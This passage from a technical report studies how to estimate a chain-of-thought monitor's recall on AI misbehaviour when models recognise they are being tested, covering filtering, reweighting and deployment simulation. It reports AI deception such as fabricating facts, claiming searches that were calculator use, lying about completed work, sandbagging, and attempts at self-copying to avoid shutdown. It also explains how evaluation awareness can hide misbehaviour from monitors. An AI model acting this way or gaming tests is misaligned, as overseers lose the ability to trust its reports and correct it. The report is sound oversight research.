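Discarding the aware transcripts gives an estimate of 60%, which is 14.5 points too low, while the pooled estimate of 71.3% is only about 3 points too low. Discarding them makes the estimate worse because it lowers the share of transcripts with long reasoning from 53% to 30%, further from the 60% in deployment.

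With other assumptions about deployment, discarding does better:

| Invented deployment | Deployment recall | Error from discarding (60%) | Error from pooling (71.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall depends only on length; 60% long | 74.5% | −14.5 points | −3.3 points |
| Recall depends only on length; 40% long | 65.0% | −5.0 points | +6.2 points |
| Recall depends only on length; 30% long | 60.3% | −0.3 points | +11.0 points |
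| Recall in each label group as in the test; 5% aware | 61.5% | −1.5 points | +9.8 points |

If recall depends only on reasoning length, discarding aware transcripts is better than pooling when less than about 41% of deployment misbehaviour has long reasoning, and pooling is better above that.

The notation from the earlier breakdown of bias shows when discarding works in general. With a for the aware share of misbehaviour, A and U for recall on aware and unaware transcripts, and primes for deployment,

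error from discarding = a′(U − A′) + (1 − a′)(U − U′)

The first term is small when few deployment transcripts are aware. If 5% are aware and the monitor's recall on those is 90%, the term is −1.5 points. Almost all the risk is in the second term, which is zero only if the monitor's recall on unaware transcripts is the same in the test and in deployment. Discarding aware transcripts therefore gives a nearly correct estimate when awareness is rare in deployment and the unaware test transcripts resemble deployment in everything else that affects recall.

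The unaware transcripts are more likely to resemble deployment if the test itself makes the model write more. The long reasoning would then largely disappear in deployment, and the 30% in the unaware group could be close to the real share. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports some evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. Its responses to evaluation-style prompts were 1,100 to 1,300 characters longer but not reliably more accurate. However, those prompts also asked the model to show its reasoning, so the extra length may have had nothing to do with awareness. If complicated tasks instead cause both suspicion and long reasoning, customers' complicated tasks will still produce long reasoning, and discarding the aware transcripts will remove ones that the developer needs.

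A filter that removes few of the misbehaving transcripts can't change the score much. Pooled recall minus recall after discarding equals the share of misbehaving transcripts dropped multiplied by the recall gap between the dropped and kept groups. In the invented data, this is 0.375 × 30, or 11.25 points. If the filter dropped 2% of the misbehaving transcripts, the change could not exceed 2 points.

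For example, the awareness filter that Gema and colleagues used removed 2.7% of transcripts with the preference cue in the user's message and 0.9% of those with the cue in a tool's output. After filtering, the difference in openness between the two groups shrank by at most 0.2 percentage points in any model, but widened by more than that in some.

### Awareness that the filter can't find

Filtering out responses that state evaluation awareness can have little effect either because the model is rarely aware or because it rarely states its awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the judge found no sign of stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and in 99.8% for one model. A developer who dropped every response with even a weak sign would keep nearly all the responses, although the models' activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

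If the judge in the invented data finds only 60% of the aware misbehaving transcripts, as in the earlier example of missed labels, discarding those transcripts lowers the true aware share from 62.5% to 40%. The monitor's 60% recall is then still measured on a set with many aware transcripts, so its recall on truly unaware transcripts could still be anywhere from 33% to 100%, as in the earlier example.

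Removing mentions of evaluation may also leave the awareness in place. After Montoya and colleagues used resampling to remove every detected mention, linear probes still distinguished test contexts from deployment contexts, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 in the two models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn reports that he and his colleagues removed examples that showed evaluation awareness from the selection phase of their anti-scheming training, but the model's awareness still rose as training continued.

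Unstated awareness can also create a false trend between models. Suppose the invented agent has a successor that misbehaves in the same runs and is just as easy to catch, but never mentions tests. The filter now removes nothing, so the reported recall rises from 60% to 71.3%. A reader would think monitorability had improved, when the agent had only stopped mentioning the test.

### Filters that make no mention of awareness

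Some tests discard data for other reasons but may still select on awareness. OpenAI's suite drops a prompt if adding a hint barely changes the answer. If p₁ is the share of runs with the hinted answer when the hint is present and p₀ is the share when it is absent, the released version keeps a prompt only if

p₁ − p₀ > 1.96 × standard error of the difference

The suite originally kept every prompt with a positive difference. Suppose a hint has no effect, but by chance the model picks the hinted answer in 11 of 30 runs with it and 8 of 30 without it. The suite would count 3 of the 11 answers as caused by the hint, and a monitor that correctly reported no influence would lose recall for missing them.

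A stricter threshold alone doesn't solve this, because useless hints pass it only when chance has exaggerated their effect. Guan and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting, which scores the monitor on different runs from those used to decide whether a prompt qualifies. They illustrate it with a simulation in which 90% of prompts have no true effect. With 1,000 prompts in that mix, the original rule would keep about half of the 900 that have no effect. With the stricter threshold and cross-fitting, about 2.5% of the 900 should pass the threshold and half of those should show a positive effect in the second set of runs, which leaves about 11.

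Cross-fitting removes the error from chance, but the prompts that qualify are still only those on which the hint works. There may be few of them. In August 2026, researchers reran the hint tests on three open-weight models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They resampled the runs 100 times and counted how many problems qualified each time:

| Problem set | Problems | Average share that qualified, by model | Problems that never qualified, by model |
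|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 19–24% | 54–62 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 16–17% | 252–289 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 3–5% | 437–461 |

On AIME, the score was based on about 17 to 22 problems. The suite reports no result if fewer than 10% of problems qualify, so MATH would have had no score for any of the three models. Different problems also qualify for different models, so two models may be scored on largely different questions from the same test. More problems would qualify with stronger hints, but a hint that sways one model may have little effect on another.

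Awareness could affect which prompts pass the filter. Suppose a hint raises the share of answers that match it from 20% to 60% when the model suspects nothing, but has no effect when the model thinks someone planted it. If the model is suspicious in 10% of runs, 56% of its answers to the hinted version match the hint overall, and with 18 runs of each version the prompt passes the threshold about two times in three. If it is suspicious in 80% of runs, the share falls to 28%, and the prompt passes about one time in ten. The filter would therefore remove most of the prompts that often made the model suspicious, even if nobody labelled transcripts for awareness.

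If suspicion makes a model resist the hint, the filter would drop more of the prompts that make it suspicious. That might make the test more like deployment, but it would also leave mainly the prompts on which the model is easily led. Other models may treat the hint as the answer the tester wants when they are suspicious, so the filter would keep more of those prompts. No one seems to have published awareness rates for the prompts the filter keeps and the ones it drops, though any developer who can read the reasoning could calculate both.

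Awareness can also remove whole tests from the score, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may never produce the three cases of misbehaviour that the suite requires for an outcome-test result. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no sandbagging score for GLM-5.3-Flash because the prompts didn't get the model to sandbag often enough. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) has no outcome-test result for DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma models, because the model didn't misbehave on the one outcome dataset available. Neither report attributes the missing result to awareness, and a model that is well behaved even when it doesn't suspect a test would also have no result. But a developer who averages the remaining tests covers only the situations in which the model misbehaved under test, and these may differ from the ones in which it would misbehave in real use.

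Studies also differ in the minimum they set for reporting a score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* excludes cases in which the intervention changed behaviour in fewer than 5% of instances, while OpenAI's threshold is 10%, so the same weak test could be included in one study and excluded from the other.

### Filtering scenarios before the run

A developer can instead remove signs of a test before the model sees them. Because this happens before the run, it can't depend on how long the model's reasoning is or what the model writes.

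Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) takes this approach. Petri is an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the users and tools in a simulated scenario while another model responds. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's turns and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before they reach the model under test. Anthropic also rewrote many of the scenario instructions. In Claude models, the new instructions alone lowered stated awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall somewhat too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

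About half of the stated awareness remains, and some of it may be impossible to remove. Anthropic distinguishes signs that come from the environment, such as inconsistent tool responses, from those that come from the task. Giving a model unusual authority or contradictory goals may make a scenario look like a test, but removing those features would also remove the temptation the scenario is meant to create.

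More realistic scenarios can also change what the test measures. After the changes, several models took fewer actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic judged from the transcripts that this was likely because opportunities for misconduct now came later and among mundane material, so some models missed them. Reflection found something similar in its own audits, where several models never tried to copy themselves to another system because they hadn't noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their work. If misbehaviour becomes rarer for this reason, the monitor's recall will be estimated from fewer cases, and those may come mainly from the scenarios with the most obvious opportunities.

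Filtering before the run can still select partly on the model's reactions. Anthropic repeatedly revised Petri to reduce stated awareness, which favours scenarios in which the tested models rarely mentioned being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues faced a related problem when they adjusted their scenarios to elicit misbehaviour. They tried each change on randomly chosen versions of a scenario and randomly chosen models, so that the final set wouldn't favour one result. Developers can use the same method when making scenarios more realistic, and should score the monitor on fresh runs.

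Realism measurements also have weaknesses. Menon's *Measuring eval awareness* found that judges who compared two transcripts rated whichever came second as more realistic. The same judges' comparisons also gave higher realism estimates than their absolute scores, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28 to 45 for Sonnet 4.5. A developer who drops scenarios below a realism threshold may therefore keep a different set if the judge or the order of the transcripts changes.

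The examples of real use that serve as the standard can also be selective. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) drew 20 coding sessions from about 3,000 donated by four research fellows. It excluded sessions of five turns or fewer, as well as those above 70,000 tokens, which might have been too long for the judge to read. These practical limits are sensible, but deployment also includes long sessions, and a standard without them offers little guidance on whether a long test scenario is realistic.

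### What to report

Anyone who discards aware transcripts should publish enough for readers to see what the filter did. Usher-Smith and colleagues ask much the same of medical researchers, citing a reporting standard that calls for the range of disease severity among the participants and for accuracy in subgroups. For the invented data, the report could be as short as this:

| Invented data set | Everything | Dropped | Kept |
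|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Misbehaving transcripts | 320 | 120 | 200 |
| Misbehaving transcripts with long reasoning | 53% | 92% | 30% |
| Recall | 71.3% | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 96.1% | 95% | 98% |
| g-mean² | 0.68 | 0.855 | 0.588 |

Readers can see from the difference in reasoning length that the 60% may reflect shorter reasoning rather than the absence of awareness. The developer should add the same breakdown for scenario type and task difficulty, and report how many transcripts it dropped for each reason. If the developer has a second measure of awareness, such as the model's answers when asked afterwards, it should also report how much awareness that measure finds in the remaining transcripts.

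The interval around the filtered figure should be calculated from the smaller sample. With 200 independent transcripts, the 95% interval for the 60% recall is about 53 to 67%. Applying the earlier design effect of 3.7 for repeated runs of the same scenarios widens it to about 47 to 73%, which includes the pooled figure.

The developer should set the exclusion rule in advance, as with the labelling threshold. Einhauser and colleagues set their cut-offs in advance, ran the analysis once and deliberately didn't look for cut-offs that would produce a more striking effect. If recall varies substantially with the awareness threshold, the developer can instead keep all the transcripts and weight them to match deployment.

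## Reweighting evaluation results toward deployment conditions

Instead of discarding aware transcripts, a developer can keep them and count each one for less. Reweighting gives every test transcript a weight, chosen so that aware transcripts make up the same share of the weighted test as they do of deployment. Pollsters do much the same when their sample contains too many retired people. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces the usual method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses it to estimate how well a sound classifier will do in deployment when the labelled examples are unrepresentative. The weight for each kind of example is

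weight = share of deployment ÷ share of test

so a kind of transcript that is twice as common in deployment as in the test counts double.

### Calculating the weights

As before, both shares have to come from misbehaving transcripts. But a developer is more likely to know what share of *all* deployment transcripts show awareness, since it can run an awareness detector on ordinary traffic without knowing which transcripts contain misbehaviour.

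Suppose 5% of the invented agent's deployment transcripts are aware, and the agent misbehaves at the same rates as in the test, which were 10% for aware transcripts and 25% for unaware ones. Out of 10,000 deployment transcripts, 500 would be aware and 9,500 unaware. Misbehaviour would appear in 50 of the aware transcripts and 2,375 of the unaware ones. Aware transcripts would therefore make up 50 ÷ 2,425, or 2.1%, of those with misbehaviour.

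| Invented data set | Labelled aware | Labelled unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misbehaving test transcripts | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Share of misbehaving deployment transcripts | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Weight | 0.055 | 1.567 |
| Misbehaving test transcripts | 120 | 200 |
| The same, weighted | 6.6 | 313.4 |
| Caught by the monitor, weighted | 5.9 | 188.0 |

Reweighted recall is (5.9 + 188.0) ÷ 320, or 60.6%. Using the earlier breakdown of bias, the unweighted test has a composition bias of (0.375 − 0.021) × 30, or 10.6 points.

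A developer who used 5% as the aware share of misbehaviour would get a recall of 61.5%, which is close to the correct figure because aware transcripts are rare in deployment. The error is larger when awareness is common. If half of all deployment transcripts were aware, they would make up 28.6% of the misbehaviour and reweighted recall would be 68.6%, but a developer who used 50% as that share would get 75%.

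Real agents misbehave far less often than this invented one in its tests, but the calculation depends on the ratio between the two misbehaviour rates, not their absolute levels. If the rates in deployment were 0.1% for aware transcripts and 0.25% for unaware ones, the aware share of misbehaviour would still be 2.1%. If aware transcripts in deployment contained misbehaviour four times as often as unaware ones, the share would be 17.4% and recall would be 65.2%.

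It's often easier to weight all 2,000 transcripts at once, including the clean ones. Each aware transcript gets a weight of 5 ÷ 60 and each unaware one 95 ÷ 40. The weighted number of misbehaving transcripts is then 485, of which the monitor caught 294, so recall is again 60.6%. The same weights give a specificity of 97.8% and a g-mean² of 0.59, compared with 0.68 unweighted. This method doesn't use misbehaviour rates explicitly, but it still assumes that the ratio between the aware and unaware rates is the same in deployment as in the test.

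With many features to match, a developer can't fill in a table by hand. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) uses inverse-odds weights instead. The developer mixes test and deployment examples, fits a model that estimates where each one came from, and weights each test example by the estimated odds that it came from deployment. These weights correct for differences in how common each kind of case is. In the paper's artificial example, a prediction model's mean squared error was 0.47 in the original population and 0.74 in the new one, because the cases it predicted badly were more common there.

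### How much precision the weights cost

If the transcripts are independent, the 95% interval for the reweighted recall of 60.6% is about 54% to 67%. Applying the earlier design effect of 3.7 for repeated runs of the same scenarios widens it to about 48% to 73%. Uncertainty in the developer's 5% estimate adds very little. If that estimate came from finding 50 aware transcripts in a random sample of 1,000, varying it across its 95% interval would move reweighted recall only between 60.5% and 60.8%.

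The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. It is roughly the number of equally weighted transcripts that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For the invented data, this is 320² ÷ (120 × 0.055² + 200 × 1.567²), or about 208. The 120 aware transcripts add the equivalent of only about eight transcripts to the 200 unaware ones.

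A developer can make extreme weights milder by raising all the weights to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces random error but leaves some of the bias in place. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* examines this trade-off. In the invented data, a power of 0.5 gives a recall of 63.0% and an effective sample size of 242. That would not be worthwhile, because it brings back 2.4 points of composition bias and narrows the interval by only about one point. Milder weights are more useful when a few transcripts dominate the estimate.

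Matching on more features tends to make the weights less equal. In the earlier example where 60% of deployment misbehaviour comes with long reasoning and recall depends only on length, deployment recall is 74.5%. An estimate of 60.6% would therefore be about 14 points too low, while weighting by both awareness and length gives 74.3%. But the test contains only 60 misbehaving transcripts with long reasoning and no evaluation awareness, and these carry 59% of the total weight under this weighting. The effective sample size falls to about 146.

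### What the estimate assumes

The 60.6% is correct, apart from sampling error, only if the monitor's recall within each label group is the same in deployment as in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) calculates deployment-weighted scores for language models under the same assumption, that the mix of inputs changes but results for a given kind of input do not. Medical researchers make a stronger assumption when they apply a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity to a new population without dividing patients into groups. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) describes this as the standard approach for tests with a yes-or-no result.

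The unaware group has almost all of the weight in the invented data, so nearly all of its within-group bias carries over into the estimate. If that group's recall differed by 10 points between test and deployment, as in the earlier example, the 60.6% estimate would be off by 9.8 points. The 54-to-67% interval doesn't account for this error. A larger test would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it more likely to contain the deployment recall.

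Reweighting also requires overlap: every kind of misbehaviour found in deployment must also occur in the test. No weight can make up for a missing kind. Suppose 30% of the invented agent's real misbehaviour occurs in sessions of several hours, while no test ran longer than 20 minutes. If the 60.6% recall is right for the other 70%, overall recall could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

Real deployments go beyond what developers test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

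The effective sample size falls when overlap is poor but not absent. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reused stored answers to school mathematics questions to estimate how well a model would do if it wrote N answers and kept the one with the highest score. At N = 1, the effective sample size was all 3,973 questions. At N = 256 it was about 25, and at N = 512 about 10, with only 0.5% of questions having any weight. But a developer calculates the effective sample size from test transcripts alone, so it can't reveal that a kind of deployment transcript is missing from the test. In the long-session example, it would still be 208.

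Finally, the labels have to be accurate in both the evaluation and deployment. In the earlier example, the judge found only 60% of aware misbehaving transcripts, and recall on truly unaware transcripts was 40%. If the judge also misses 40% of the aware misbehaviour in deployment, the true aware share there is 3.4% instead of 2.1%, and deployment recall is about 42%. Reweighting by the judge's labels would overestimate deployment recall by 19 percentage points.

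Replacing the assumed misbehaviour rates with observed ones is also difficult, because a developer knows the outcomes of only some deployment transcripts, and these may not be typical. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes an estimator for cases where the population changes and labels are available only selectively.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Few developers have published the aware share of their real traffic. OpenAI did so in June 2026 in a study of another approach, which changes the test itself instead of the weights. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with one model and had another model write the next reply:

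1. They drew user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, kept everything up to and including each message, and removed the rest.
2. The new model wrote the next reply in an environment similar to the real product.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions counted how many replies showed each known kind. These rates were the forecast.
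5. After release, the same graders measured the new model's real conversations, so that the researchers could check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. Most of the study covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

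Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests, using three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor looked for reasoning in which the model explicitly recognised that its alignment was being evaluated, and another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model would be graded or overseen.

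| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Awareness stated in reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
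| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Simulated conversations were close to real ones on all three measures, and the largest difference was a factor of 2.6 in stated awareness. The comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model would be continuing those of an older model.

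The 26.8% rate for the scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 datasets. In that dataset, which covers sabotaging a safety evaluation, GPT-5.2 stated awareness in 43.68% of about 6,000 transcripts. The combined rate in the other 14 datasets was just under 2%, and eight of them had a rate of zero. The pooled rate therefore depends heavily on how many transcripts each dataset contributes. A developer should calculate weights separately for each type of scenario where it can, or at least check whether one scenario supplies most of the transcripts with stated awareness.

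### When weighting amounts to discarding

Stated awareness was 26.8% in the scheming tests and 0.018% in real conversations, so reweighting would give each aware test transcript about one two-thousandth the weight of an unaware one. If the invented agent had the same 0.018% rate in deployment, its reweighted recall would round to 60.0%, the same as after discarding the aware transcripts.

In such a case, reweighting has all the same problems as discarding the aware transcripts. Aware transcripts would change the estimate by even one point only if they contained misbehaviour about 190 times as often as unaware ones in deployment. That is possible when misbehaviour is rare, but a developer would need evidence for it.

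These rates come from chat, and the difference appears to be smaller for coding agents. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that models stated they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of cases in one OpenAI test and in 4.6 to 23.5% of cases in comparable real Codex use. Awareness rates from chat are therefore a poor basis for weighting tests of agents.

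### When there is almost nothing to weight

Reweighting by GPT-5.2's classifications creates a worse problem. GPT-5.2 classified 99.99% of about 10,000 scheming transcripts as tests, leaving only one classified as real use. Among real conversations, 94.6% were classified as real use. To match deployment, the single transcript would need a weight of about 9,500 and the others about 0.05 each, which would reduce the effective sample size to 1.1.

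If that one transcript contained no misbehaviour, the developer couldn't calculate reweighted recall. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 classified no transcripts as real use, so even the weight would be undefined. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of misbehaviour in transcripts recognisable as tests, and 5.4% of misbehaviour in deployment occurred in such transcripts. With no evidence about the rest, deployment recall could be anywhere from 5% to 99%.

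Running more of the same tests would hardly help, because almost all the new transcripts would also be recognisable as tests. The few exceptions might be unusual in other ways, such as coming from runs that ended early.

Stated awareness therefore marks about 73% of the scheming transcripts as unaware and usable, while GPT-5.2's classification of finished transcripts marks essentially none. The classification probably overstates the problem, because a model may recognise a finished transcript as a test without having thought about tests during the run. Williams and colleagues read the classifier's reasoning and found that its judgements seemed to depend largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests were mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

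Overlap matters only for features that affect recall. A request for "solution.py" may identify a transcript as a test without changing how openly the model writes about cheating. If so, the monitor's recall could still carry over to deployment. But reweighting can't show this, so a developer would need separate evidence, for example from experiments that change the file name and measure recall.

### How accurate the forecasts were

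Regenerating replies from real conversations avoids most of this problem because the prompts are real. The method's forecasts of misbehaviour rates are the best available evidence of how closely the simulated conversations match deployment.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with an existing OpenAI test built from prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 and the existing test in seven. Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the existing test in 16.

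The simulation did no better than a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis failed. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

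The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release and an update to the method, but before they looked at production results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. With the corrected figures, the simulation beat the existing test in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

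The largest error was in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the rates seen in production, so any difference came from the simulated environment. They then compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written in GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of starting from an older model's traffic. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulation software and the production software,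 and they have since fixed that difference.

These two sources of error resemble the two parts of the bias in a monitor's recall. Using an older model's conversations changes the mix of situations, much like composition bias, and reweighting the conversations could correct some of that change. A flawed environment makes the model act differently in the same situation, much like within-group bias, and reweighting would not correct it. Flawed environments caused the largest errors in this study.

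The simulation did better at forecasting evaluation awareness. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would say it was being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues report that the actual rate was 2.2, compared with 10.3 for GPT-5.2. A developer could therefore use a simulation before release to estimate how often a model will say this in deployment, which is needed to calculate the evaluation weights. The simulation should use recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain part of that variation.

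### Simulated tools

Monitors matter most for agents, which are also the hardest systems to simulate. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Recreating all of these in their original state is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using GPT-5.5 to replay sessions originally run by GPT-5.4. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated continuations in random order and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database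 of past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart at all.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, and had also tuned the judge's instructions between rounds. A different or stronger judge might notice what this one missed. The original session also helps less when the new model departs from it. This is a problem for measuring misbehaviour, because a model that deletes files its predecessor left alone departs from the recorded session at the moment researchers want to study.

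In a December 2026 post, OpenAI warns that even when a task comes from real use, inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that the environment is artificial and influence what the model does. It expects models to get better at noticing these inconsistencies and says developers need to keep checking simulations against live deployment.

### The version with public chats

Outside researchers usually have no access to a developer's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same method to WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each,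 and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in production.

On average, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Calculator hacking, a problem specific to GPT-5.1, also appeared with WildChat at a rate similar to its real one. In a direct comparison for three models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data.

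The public version did worse on the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or about having completed work, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

An outside researcher also usually can't see the model's chain of thought. For misalignment categories, hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, so outsiders can still make rough forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Estimating monitorability would be much harder for them, because without the reasoning they can test only monitors that read actions and answers.

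### From misbehaviour rates to monitor recall

Both versions forecast how often a model misbehaves, but neither measures what share of that misbehaviour a monitor catches. A developer can't calculate that share from the published rates.

The main obstacle is that the graders resemble the monitor, because they read the model's full reasoning when grading the misalignment categories. For example, the study counts a fabricated fact only when the model presents something as true after indicating in its chain of thought that it isn't. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would probably do very well on those cases, because the definition excludes any fabrication that the reasoning conceals.

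To measure recall, a developer would need to identify misbehaviour without relying on the model's reasoning. For some of the study's categories, the developer could use system records to check whether a "search" in the browser was actually a calculation, or whether a model that promised to keep working in the background did so. The developer could regenerate replies from real conversations, label them using these records, and run the monitor on the same transcripts. The developer would also need to let agents continue for many steps, because a monitor for agents has to judge behaviour that may develop over a whole session. The study's main experiments generated only the next reply.

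By Anglin's earlier calculation, the developer would also need roughly 320 transcripts of misbehavior to estimate a recall of about 70% to within 5 points. Collecting them would take about 900,000 conversations at calculator hacking's real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, and nearly 19 million at the rate the simulation produced.

More efficient sampling could reduce these numbers. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, shows rare harmful behaviour. They blended its next-token predictions with those of a less safe variant, which made misbehaviour more frequent, and corrected for this when calculating the rate. However, the blended model may also write about its misbehaviour differently from the original model, so a monitor's unadjusted recall on its transcripts could be misleading.

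*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids that difficulty because the original model writes all the text. The method produces a set of weighted responses from which a researcher can estimate the probability of several different rare events without generating anything new. A developer could define one event as misbehaviour and another as misbehaviour that the monitor misses, and then calculate

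recall = 1 − P(misbehaviour without an alert) ÷ P(misbehaviour)

If the sampling had concentrated on blatant cases, though, the estimate of missed misbehaviour could still be very uncertain.

OpenAI already has much of what this would require. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI evaluates monitorability before deployment and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It could run those monitors on simulated sessions and use the tool records, rather than a grader that reads the reasoning, to determine whether the agent misbehaved.

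## Checking the estimate against real production traffic

The two estimates of the invented agent's deployment recall, 60.6% from reweighting and 60.0% from discarding the aware transcripts, both use the monitor's recall on unaware transcripts in the test. A developer can check that recall only against misbehaviour from real use. Deployment produces many transcripts but few cases of misbehaviour, and the developer knows least about the cases its monitor missed. OpenAI also says in a post on measuring alignment that a rare failure may take a long time to appear and that monitors may miss it when it does.

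### Why misses go uncounted

Companies that run a monitor usually have people read only the transcripts it flags, so nobody counts the cases it misses. This causes an error that medical researchers call verification bias. If doctors order biopsies only after positive scans, the hospital's records will contain almost no cancers that the scans missed.

Suppose the invented developer deploys its agent and runs the same monitor, at the same alert threshold, on a million transcripts. The monitor raises 1,000 alerts, and reviewers confirm 300 of them as misbehaviour. Recall calculated from those transcripts alone is 300 ÷ 300, or 100%. The reviewers then read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 transcripts without an alert and find two misses. If the developer pools both sets of transcripts, the recall estimate is 300 ÷ 302, or 99.3%, which is hardly more accurate.

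The mistake is to count the two misses at face value. They came from a sample of about 1% of the transcripts without an alert, so each stands for about 100 misses. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for medical tests in 1983. In terms of a monitor, it is

recall = P(alert) × P(misbehaviour | alert) ÷ [P(alert) × P(misbehaviour | alert) + P(no alert) × P(misbehaviour | no alert)]

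where P(misbehaviour | alert) is the share of alerts that turn out to be misbehaviour. For the invented audit, this gives

0.001 × 0.3 ÷ (0.001 × 0.3 + 0.999 × 0.0002) = 60.0%

The correction assumes that, among transcripts with the same monitor verdict, reviewers are no more likely to open one that contains misbehavior than one that doesn't. Random sampling ensures this, but reviewing transcripts because customers complained does not. If customers complained about 500 transcripts without alerts, and reviewers found 40 misses among them, adding these to the random sample would give 42 misses in 10,500 transcripts. That would imply almost 4,000 misses overall and a recall of 7%.

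The developer should instead treat the transcripts with complaints as a separate group that the reviewers have read in full. The estimated misses are then 40 in that group and about 200 in the transcripts without a complaint, which gives a recall of 56%. Begg and Greenes's method extends to any recorded feature that affects which transcripts people review, as long as the developer applies the correction separately within each group.

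### Finding more of the misses

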